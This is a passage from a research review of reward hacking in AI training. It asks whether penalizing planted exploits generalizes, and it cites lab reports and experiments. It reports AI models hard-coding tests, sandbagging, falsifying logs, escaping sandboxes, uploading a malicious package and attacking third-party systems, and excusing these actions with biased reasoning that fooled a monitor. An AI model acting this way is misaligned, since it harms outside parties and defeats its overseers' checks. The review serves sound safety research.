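*It's Just a Small Weapon* includes a comparison with ordinary training for two models with character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. The researchers trained both without a penalty for cheating on SWE-smith, a set of repository tasks they had not deliberately made exploitable.

On the repository tasks in ImpossibleBench, both models cheated less after this training. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the cheating rate stayed at 0.5% for the first model and rose to 6.4% for the second. After training on tasks that rewarded cheating, these rates were 52% and 13%. Ordinary coding practice without any planted loopholes can therefore reduce cheating on exploits absent from training.

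In the two experiments with a similar comparison, copies penalized for using a planted loophole cheated more than copies trained without one. The difference was large in Wu and Tang's experiment. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the penalized copies hard-coded 28.8% of LeetCode attempts, compared with 7.2% for copies trained only on secure LeetCode problems. This second comparison is uneven because the secure copies had practiced on LeetCode, while the penalized copies had practiced on the number puzzle. Both experiments also used incomplete or inaccurate detectors. If the labels were exact and the developer could detect every use of the loophole, the penalized model might do as well as a copy trained without the loophole, as it did in the Qwen3-4B experiments.

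Whether a mitigation appears to transfer can also depend on the benchmark. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested whether mixing in reinforcement learning based on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model, could counteract training that rewarded cheating. Compared with mixing in ordinary chat, this lowered cheating on School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with gradable shortcuts, from 37% to 26% in one model and from 37% to 24% in the other. On ImpossibleBench, the models cheated at least as much as they did with ordinary chat.

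### Results by distance and the missing test

The table orders the experiments by how much the test differed from the training. Khalifa and colleagues' rates are shares of solutions that passed the visible tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The last column gives the model's rate before reinforcement learning unless otherwise noted.

| Distance | Experiment | Penalized in training | Tested afterward | Without penalty | With penalty | Reference rate |
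|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same loophole, new problems | Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini | Overwriting the tests | Overwriting the tests | 99.9% | 24.9% | 2.5% (trained without the loophole) |
| Same loophole, new problems | Wu and Tang, Llama-3.2-3B | Overwriting the tests | Overwriting the tests | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% (trained without the loophole) |
| Variant, unpenalized during training | Ward and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Replacing the check | Deleting one rule from the check | Mostly replaced the whole check | About 26% | 1.6% |
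| Different exploit | Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Editing either file | Hard-coding on HumanEval | 38% | 15% | 3% |
| Different exploit | Ward and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Replacing the check | Hard-coding on LeetCode | 31.2% | 28.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural loophole | None found | – | – | – | – | – |
| Across domains | Anthropic, 2024 | Sycophancy | Tampering with the reward | 0.14% | Lower, but above zero | 0 in 100,000 (never taught to cheat) |
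| Across domains, detector probably transferred | Beigi and colleagues | Sycophancy | Code gaming | 61.3% | 48.2% | 4.2% |
| Across domains, detector probably transferred | Beigi and colleagues | Code gaming | Sycophancy | 72.4% | 54.8% | 36.2% |

No published experiment appears to have penalized planted exploits and then tested the model on natural loopholes. The closest is the hard-coding test by Khalifa and colleagues. Its weakness is realistic, because real benchmarks often have too few tests, but the researchers chose which tests the model could see. Xiaomi's work on *MiMo-V2.6* did involve natural exploits, but the team added training examples about alignment, cleaned the tasks and audited attempts in the same project, so the model's low rate of cheating cannot be credited to any one of these measures.

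The existing experiments were also unsuitable for testing most natural exploits. Those that penalized coding exploits used models with at most 8 billion parameters and allowed only one response per attempt. Copying a fix from a repository's history, for example, takes several commands, and the model must find the fix before it can decide whether to use it.

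## What laboratory reports show

AI companies train much larger models than the ones in these experiments, on tasks that contain natural loopholes, so their reports could provide some of the missing evidence. Several describe large drops in cheating or closely related behavior. But the companies usually changed several parts of training at once, and none of the reports isolates the effect of penalizing planted exploits. Anthropic came closest when it trained one model with and without extra tasks that reward stopping.

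### Two versions of Claude Mythos 5

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then used credentials from one of the systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly asserted that the internet it was using was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

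Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To find the cause, the company examined its alignment environments. It builds each one by taking an ordinary task that trains some skill and adding a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

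Penalizing planted loopholes requires a detector for each exploit, and an exploit without a detector still earns the full reward. A blocked task, by contrast, has no honest solution, so the developer knows that any apparent success is a workaround, even if nobody foresaw it. However, the model practices restraint only on tasks it cannot complete, whereas many natural loopholes occur in tasks that also have an honest solution.

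Anthropic trained Mythos 5 twice. The first training run included early versions of a few blocked tasks. The second left them out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic had very little evidence that the blocked tasks helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The model from the second run did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that model much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

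Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. After follow-up experiments, it no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it thinks removing them probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with later models. Comparing the two versions is not enough to establish this, because the penalty for clarifying questions could also have taught the model to press ahead when it should have checked. But the comparison shows how easily a developer can overlook such an effect. Anthropic's pre-release tests found only a small difference between the versions, and the one it chose later caused the most serious of the four incidents.

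### Two branches from one checkpoint

Anthropic later made a more direct comparison. It took a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it on a more diverse set of alignment environments. It then compared the result with the released model, which came from the same checkpoint.

The test had 12 simulated situations. In some, the model had a narrow task, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, and could pursue it by publishing a malicious package or attacking machines outside the permitted network. Anthropic ran each situation five times, for 60 runs per checkpoint, and a language model rated each run for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. One example of severely biased reasoning was the argument that publishing a package to a registry is not really attacking the registry.

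| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The released model improved by 1.1 points without the added tasks, so the other branch's fall of 2.4 points from the shared checkpoint overstates their effect. The difference between the two branches, 1.3 points, is a better estimate.

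Even this may be too high. Anthropic built the 12 situations to elicit biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and its other released models, so it favored situations where the released model does badly. A new branch could score somewhat better on such a test without being better in general. The branches may also have differed in other ways. For example, if the new one did not penalize clarifying questions, that could explain part of its advantage.

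The experiment also compares only one pair of branches from one model. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, training runs with identical settings ended very differently, so another pair of Mythos 5 branches might show a larger effect or none.

The result is still evidence of transfer. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models, and simulated cyberattacks are fairly different from ordinary tasks with an obstacle added, though both tempt the model to overstep a limit to finish its task. But the training did not penalize planted exploits, and the outcome was a rating of the model's reasoning, not the share of coding attempts in which it cheated.

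### From biased reasoning to cheating

Biased reasoning and cheating overlap. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for milder forms of biased reasoning, and the most common was an argument that breaking a rule would not matter because the tests would not detect it. The table lists the five main forms, which together account for over 99% of the flagged episodes.

| Form of biased reasoning | Share of flagged episodes | Example |
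|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | 42.1% | The model decides that force-quitting a program breaks the rules, but does it because only the final state of a file counts |
| "Manufactured excuse to give up" | 18.6% | After wavering over whether a task can be done, the model settles on saying that it cannot |
| "Answer-key guessing" | 15.5% | It concludes that the answer is 7 but gives 6, because it expects the answer key to say 6 |
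| "Finding a loophole" | 12.7% | It decides that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules and therefore acceptable |
| "Explaining away failures" | 10.5% | It cannot work out why a test fails and dismisses the failure as unrelated |

About 70% of the flagged episodes involve unchecked rules, answer keys or loopholes, forms that are close to reward hacking as defined here. Anthropic's classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% near the end, so the argument about unchecked rules appeared in roughly one episode in a hundred.

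The figures for different models cast some doubt on whether a method that reduces biased reasoning also reduces cheating. Late in training, the classifier flagged 2.5% of episodes for Claude Mythos 5.1, slightly more than for Mythos 5, but on the simulated situations Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6 and Mythos 5 about 4. Claude Opus 5 improved from 4.4 to 1.7 on the simulations during training, while its rate of mild biased reasoning in training episodes stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. The models trained on different mixtures of tasks, so their rates are hard to compare, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe forms are related. A model could therefore stop making excuses for cyberattacks but still exploit unchecked rules in coding tasks.

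Some of Mythos 5's training tasks were also impossible by accident, because flaws had made the intended solution unavailable on certain tasks that involved operating a simulated website or application. The model tried to finish anyway, sometimes by inventing data, guessing passwords or bypassing a login, and justified this by saying that the environment was not real. These tasks were similar to Anthropic's blocked tasks, except that stopping was not the only behavior that could earn reward. The behavior fell from 0.65% of episodes on such tasks to 0.14% as training went on, so Anthropic found no clear sign that training was reinforcing it. The company has since repaired or removed many of the tasks.

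Biased reasoning can also weaken the detectors on which a penalty depends. Anthropic later reviewed the PyPI incident with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. If a developer used a monitor like this to assign penalties, an exploit accompanied by a good excuse could keep its full reward, and training would reinforce both the exploit and the excuse. A detector that logs access to a planted file would not be affected by the model's excuses.

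Rewarding a model for stopping also does little if the model has no way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to someone else. Similarly, GPT-5 cheated much less on ImpossibleBench when it had the option to hand a problem to a human.

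### Cleaner tasks in the same period

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) contains the company's most direct statement about cheating. It reports evidence that alignment environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and the tendency to pursue reward for its own sake, but it gives no figures for this effect. The evidence comes from research on a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat, so the starting rate was probably much higher than in an ordinary model, and a substantial reduction in that model may correspond to a small one in others.

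The same post describes a large effort to remove loopholes from training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after it noticed signs of reward hacking. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments. It had learned to address a grader this way on tasks that mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. Anthropic changed the tasks responsible and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared.

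By spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired task to pass review again. During this time it flagged the more than 10% of tasks mentioned earlier. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

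These repairs make trends across Claude models hard to interpret. A later model may cheat less because it practiced on more blocked tasks, or because fewer of its ordinary tasks rewarded cheating. Anthropic credits both, and reports that training tasks that are vulnerable to cheating or impossible without it contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

The two measures may also depend on each other. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, the model could still learn another exploit that earned full reward when one was penalized. Repairing tasks removes many of these alternatives. The same penalty or reward for stopping could therefore work well on Anthropic's cleaned tasks and poorly on tasks that still contain many natural loopholes.

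Over the summer, Anthropic also added a monitor to some of its riskier training tasks to catch attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed environment where a model works. It adapted the monitor so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. This is a reasonable precaution, given the argument that penalties can teach a model when cheating is safe, but it is another change to the training of later models.

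### Discouraging cheating in production tasks

An earlier Anthropic experiment, summarized in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, included a run that discouraged cheating on real training tasks. In that experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on synthetic documents and then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and around the time it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes, it also began to score worse on all six of the researchers' tests of misalignment, which covered behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

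When the researchers discouraged cheating in a comparison run on the same coding tasks, misalignment scores did not rise. This suggests that a penalty can prevent the wider misalignment that comes with learning to cheat, at least when it keeps the model from learning to cheat at all. Preventing cheating was one of three measures that worked, along with more varied safety training and inoculation prompting.

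As in the LeetCode experiments, the penalty prevented a problem that training would otherwise have caused. This does not show that the penalty makes a model better than it was before training. The six tests also measured general misconduct, not the use of coding loopholes absent from training, so a model could pass all six and still copy a fix from a repository's history.

It is also unclear how often cheating leads to wider misalignment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, including Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, on problems from programming contests. They reproduced the cheating more reliably than the misalignment. Low misalignment scores after a penalty therefore do not by themselves show that the penalty worked, because the scores might have been low without it.

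OpenAI has also trained models on tasks that they cannot complete. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document reporting safety tests of the model, describes this training and how often the model deceived users in real traffic. Real traffic is useful evidence because it contains no planted exploits. But deception includes much more than exploiting loopholes, and a model can falsely claim to have finished a task without exploiting one. GPT-5 also differed from OpenAI's earlier models in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the impossible tasks.

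### Impossible coding tasks in system cards

Some of Anthropic's system cards report how often a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Two online summaries give the results for three models from 2026. *Reward Hacking* gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Allthings.how gives those for Opus 4.7 and reports the same rates for Opus 4.6 as *Reward Hacking*.

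| Model | Hack rate without the instruction | Hack rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as its predecessor when it was not told to avoid cheating, but only a third as often as its predecessor when it was. The changes in its training seem to have made it more responsive to the instruction without making it less inclined to cheat. The rate without the instruction matters more for judging transfer to unplanted loopholes, because people who don't know about a loophole are unlikely to warn a model about it.

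Anthropic's study of the incidents supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, the model acted against that company's systems in about 69% of samples. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a firmer prohibition in the user's message lowered it to zero.

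The differences in the first column may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts per model, although the true number could be larger. By the formula given earlier, it would take about 670 attempts per model to reliably detect a fall from 45% to 37.5%. The difference between 37.5% and 12.5% is much harder to attribute to chance, even with only 40 attempts per model.

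An instruction can also have the opposite effect on other kinds of task. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time without the instruction and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), which a developer who had measured only coding would not have expected.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, has no separate section on impossible coding tasks, which makes the series hard to continue. It reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported, a related form of honesty. It also notes that the model tended to reason about how its work would be graded, though this appeared to have modest effects on its behavior. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about its grader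 and adapts its behavior to what that grader seems to reward. A model that reasons about its grader may behave differently on a system card's tests than in ordinary work, where there may be no grader.

### Sandbox escapes in the newest Claude models

Anthropic has published figures for its most recent models on a related behavior, escaping from a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. It describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could complete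 only by escaping. The rates below are the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox.

| Model | Used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The result for Mythos 5.2 also applies to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

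With this many scenarios, chance cannot explain a fall from 39% to 3.1%, but the test is similar to the training. Most of the scenarios present a task that the model cannot complete within its limits, as Anthropic's blocked tasks do, and the company has been adding more blocked tasks since it released Mythos 5. The newer models may have learned to recognize this kind of situation and stop. That would be useful, because real agents run into obstacles, but it would only be transfer to a variant of the training. The sandbox's weaknesses were also planted, so the results do not show how the models treat natural loopholes.

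The rates also depend heavily on how Anthropic builds the test. For its September assessment, the company wrote different escape scenarios, which involved software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of those runs. Mythos 5.1 never did, but its rate on the later test was 21%.

A low rate on one test of boundaries does not guarantee a low rate on another, and even the ranking of models changes between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of escape attempts in September, at 70%. But in simulated capture-the-flag exercises from the same assessment, it took a severely harmful action in 27% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

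Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had no confirmed explanation for the differences between its models. It suspected that reward hacking in training was the main cause and believed that newer models had benefited from the removal of exploitable tasks. If so, much of the improvement may have come from no longer rewarding cheating, rather than from training models not to cheat when they could.

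### Gray Swan's comparison of developers

Results from developers' own tests are not comparable between companies. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for models from several developers. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places and that Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself.

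Recent models from other companies cheated far more. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences in training could explain the gap, but the models also differ in size and ability, and a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat.

The test had only 25 scenarios, which limits what the lowest rates can show. If Gray Swan had run each scenario once and scored it as cheating or not, the lowest possible rate above zero would have been 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated runs or some kind of averaging. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2. If it cheated in that scenario only a fifth of the time, its rate would be 0.8%. The difference between the leading models could therefore come from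 their behavior in a single scenario, but the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for that.

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a hack rate very close to zero, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that had 100 independent opportunities a day and took 0.8% of them would cheat at least once on about 55% of days. Opportunities in ordinary work may also differ from the 25 in the benchmark, and Roth and colleagues found that hack rates can vary greatly between sets of tasks.

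A model can also respond badly to a loophole without exploiting it. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* describes an experiment by Goodhart Labs, which asked Fable 5.2 to solve difficult arithmetic problems in its head. The tool for entering answers could also serve as a calculator. The model hardly ever used it to cheat, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the calculator available and 6 of 19 without it. It also solved more problems per run without the calculator. If the calculator made no difference, a gap this large in how often the model gave up early would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the finding needs repeating.

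Goodhart Labs interprets the early stopping as saving effort, not deliberately hiding ability. Training that rewards stopping could plausibly produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show where the behavior came from. Anthropic once worried that its blocked tasks made models lazy, but later decided that they were not particularly to blame. The results suggest that a hack rate should be read alongside the share of solvable tasks a model abandons, since a model that quits whenever it notices a shortcut would have a hack rate of zero.

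No developer appears to have published an experiment that explains why its newest models cheat less. Anthropic has disclosed the most, but it credits both its repairs and its alignment environments without saying how much each contributed. A low cheating rate such as GPT-6.2 Astra's could come from penalties, cleaner tasks, greater ability or better recognition of tests, and the benchmark cannot show which.

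## Learned value, pattern avoidance or fear of detection

Khalifa and colleagues found that a model hard-coded less after they penalized it for editing files. The model may have learned a value, avoided hard-coding because it resembled the penalized exploits, or expected to be detected. The hack rate is consistent with all three explanations.

Suppose two penalized models each cheat in 2% of test attempts. The first cheats equally often on every kind of task. The second cheats only on tasks that seem unmonitored, which make up 5% of the test, and it cheats in 40% of its attempts at those. If half of the tasks in real use seem unmonitored, the first model still cheats 2% of the time, but the second cheats 20% of the time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the same problem in training. An aligned model and one that seeks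 its grader's approval can behave identically while a grader is watching, so training against misconduct may change only what the model believes will earn reward.

To find out why a model doesn't exploit a loophole, researchers have to vary something besides the loophole, such as the apparent grader, the model's beliefs or its earlier training. Nobody appears to have done this with a model penalized for planted exploits, so the evidence comes from other models.

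### Misconduct that depends on a visible grader

An Opus-class model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat shows how much learned misconduct can depend on the setting. Anthropic trained it on 80 real training environments where models had cheated in earlier runs or a quality review had found exploitable flaws. The company then tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises, in which another language model made up the result of every command.

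The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated machines, including some belonging to third parties. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a copy of the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier copy is strong evidence that training on exploitable tasks caused the change.

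According to Astral Codex Ten, however, the model was no worse than an ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. It complied once the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

A model might avoid exploits only when its work is graded, since developers apply the penalty only in graded tasks. For example, it might leave the git history alone on a benchmark but copy a fix from it in a user's repository. This result would count against a learned value, which should carry over to the user's repository. Pattern avoidance could explain it if the model had learned to associate the penalty specifically with graded tasks, and fear of detection could explain it if the model took the missing grader as a sign that nobody would check.

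The harm might be limited, because Anthropic's model also misbehaved less when there was no grader. The risk is greater in ambiguous settings, such as a user's repository where the model treats the test suite as a score to raise but nothing resembles the detector from training.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports a more direct test of the grader's influence. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a script or a person would evaluate the answer. They measured how the internal activations of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, differed between the prompts in each pair, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model worked on other tasks. Steering toward a human evaluator made the model more likely to give better but lower-scoring answers on School of Reward Hacks, and to play fairly against a chess engine that it could beat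 by replacing the game files. Steering toward an automated grader made it more likely to commit corporate espionage or kill someone in simulated scenarios, but not more likely to commit blackmail.

A reader of the post pointed out that the prompts differed in both the evaluator and the standard, since the script checked for correctness and the person judged overall quality. The reader tested these differences separately, measuring the gap between an answer's score under the flawed grading rule and its general quality. Steering from a person to a script raised the gap from 8 to 30, while steering from quality to correctness raised it only from 11 to 16. The type of evaluator therefore seems to affect this kind of cheating more than the standard it applies. The original steering direction was only weakly related to whether a person would see the answer, which is some evidence against fear of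 detection as the explanation.

ImpossibleBench found the opposite. The model cheated more when the researchers steered it toward a human evaluator. It usually explained at length why it had satisfied a wrong test, and the researchers suspect that it expected the user to read the explanation. If so, a model that cheats openly could have a higher hack rate than a less honest one.

*RL creates split personas* hypothesizes more broadly that a model can have one persona that behaves well in alignment tests and another that cheats in automatically graded tasks. If so, a penalty in coding tasks would affect the cheating persona, but safety training in conversation might not. That would fit the Anthropic experiment described by The Decoder, in which such training corrected the model's behavior in chat but not in programming. The hypothesis also implies that if a model recognizes a test as an alignment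 test, a low hack rate there is weak evidence that it won't cheat elsewhere.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a method for measuring how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. They train two copies of the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses comprehensions:

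grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero. Including the developer's preference matters because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

As a check, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

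They then measured the gap in checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, taken before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In one coding test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it cannot finish the task without it. The late checkpoint's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task strongly affected whether it kept its promise. The same belief affected the early checkpoint much less.

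A developer could apply the same method to a penalized model and its unpenalized copy. If the penalized model stops cheating only when it believes that graders reward honesty, a learned value is unlikely to be the cause. If it cheats at a similar rate whatever it believes about graders, the result would fit both a learned value and pattern avoidance. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader. A model could also refrain out of habit.

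Researchers who accept these results still disagree about how much ordinary behavior they explain. In the comments on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, Nostalgebraist agreed that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argued that many everyday faults are habits. For example, Claude Opus readily acknowledges that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, then produces more of it. Habitual restraint might survive a change in the model's beliefs, but only in situations that trigger the habit.

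### Whether o3 improved for the right reasons

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3. The user asks for one kind of number, but a stray note in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards another. The model followed the note more often as capabilities training progressed. By the end, it sometimes did so even when the prompt described this as misaligned and unwanted. The released version of o3, which had also received safety training, followed the note less.

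Threats of detection had a limited effect on the late checkpoint. It still sometimes followed the note when the prompt made an audit almost certain or warned that a person would review its reasoning. It often concluded that the warning was a bluff. A penalized model might take such a warning more seriously because it has lost reward for cheating before. A model could also disbelieve researchers who tell it that cheating will go unnoticed.

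One commenter argued that o3 later improved "for mostly the right reasons". The commenter guessed that OpenAI had not trained the model on tests like this one, so o3 had probably not just become better at hiding its cheating. They also thought that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not have followed the note in the first place, because doing so exposed its misalignment too easily.

A researcher involved in the work disagreed. The released o3 still cheated in production, and earlier experiments had shown that it behaved well partly because it recognized alignment tests. The researcher was willing to bet that this recognition also explained much of its restraint on the toy test, but had not run experiments to confirm it. The researcher also responded to the point about hidden goals, arguing that a model could reasonably expect no serious consequences from being caught at something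 so minor.

The same disagreement could arise over a penalty for planted exploits. If cheating falls on exploits that were absent from training, the model has learned more than a list of forbidden actions. However, it may have learned to recognize traps, which would also help it avoid new ones. A stray note about a grader looks more like a trap than most natural loopholes do. The researcher suggested that the two sides were partly using different standards, reduction and elimination. A large reduction would be useful to a developer, but the remaining cheating could be harder to detect.

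Other tests of o3 had mixed results. OpenAI compared a late checkpoint with the released model, measuring how often each engaged in misconduct and how often each reasoned about graders or oversight that the scenario did not mention. The results below are shares of attempts.

| Test | Reasoning about graders or oversight | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% before, 2.7% after | 95.2% before, 0.7% after |
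| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% before, 54.5% after | 1.7% before, 10.8% after |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, reasoning about graders or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. If the model had learned to value honesty in general, it should have behaved better on both tests in the table, so the increase in deliberate underperformance is evidence against that explanation. The result for falsified logs is consistent with a learned value, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model may instead have learned not to mention its reasoning about graders. OpenAI is still working on a way to distinguish the two.

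### Values and later rewards for cheating

If a penalized model cheats on a natural loophole, it may never have learned a value against cheating, or later rewards may have overwritten that value. *It's Just a Small Weapon* helps separate these possibilities, because the researchers first taught values to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and then rewarded it for breaking them.

The researchers wrote two constitutions with five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. One constitution only assigned the rules to the model, while the other justified them by American interests. They trained a version of the model on each constitution, using documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model's answers followed the constitution. They then rewarded both versions and the original model for cheating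 in multi-step coding tasks, and tested all three on ImpossibleBench, which they had kept out of training.

The original model's hack rate on the LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and the difference between the two versions was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same training. Continuing to reward them for following their constitutions did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench. The constitution questions made up about a quarter of the text in each training step. They covered gaming a metric, but only in single exchanges, which were very different from the coding tasks.

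On repository tasks, the value seems to have been missing from the start. Before any training that rewarded cheating, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original on ImpossibleBench's repository tasks, so later training had little restraint to remove. On the short written tasks in School of Reward Hacks, they cheated less than the original before that training and still cheated about half as often after it.

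The researchers also rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, and this later training did overcome their earlier restraint. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The character-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. They still knew their rules but interpreted them more narrowly. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

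A developer who tests a penalized model only at the end of training could therefore miss a value that the model learned and then lost, so it would help to test during training as well. If cheating on held-out exploits falls and then rises as the model discovers exploits that no detector covers, later rewards probably undid a broader change. If cheating never falls, the penalty probably taught only narrow avoidance.

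Values can also change which exploits a model uses. On repository tasks, three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. The training did not penalize cheating that a monitor caught, so this difference need not mean that the models were trying to avoid detection. They may have avoided blatant exploits and kept using those that were easier to justify. The paper also cites an experiment by Colognese and Ward, who trained models to have an anti-cheating character and then rewarded cheating. The models that learned to cheat made more excuses in their reasoning and more often did not mention the exploit.

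### Documents about cheating

Training can also change how often a model cheats even when it doesn't penalize or reward any exploit. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude, one describing it as a model that never cheats and the other as a model that often does. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The researchers trained separate copies of several models on each set and tested them on file-handling tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, for example by exaggerating a product's features in a review. The table shows the results for the two most capable models.

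| Model and measure | No documents | "Claude never cheats" | "Claude often cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, cheating | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
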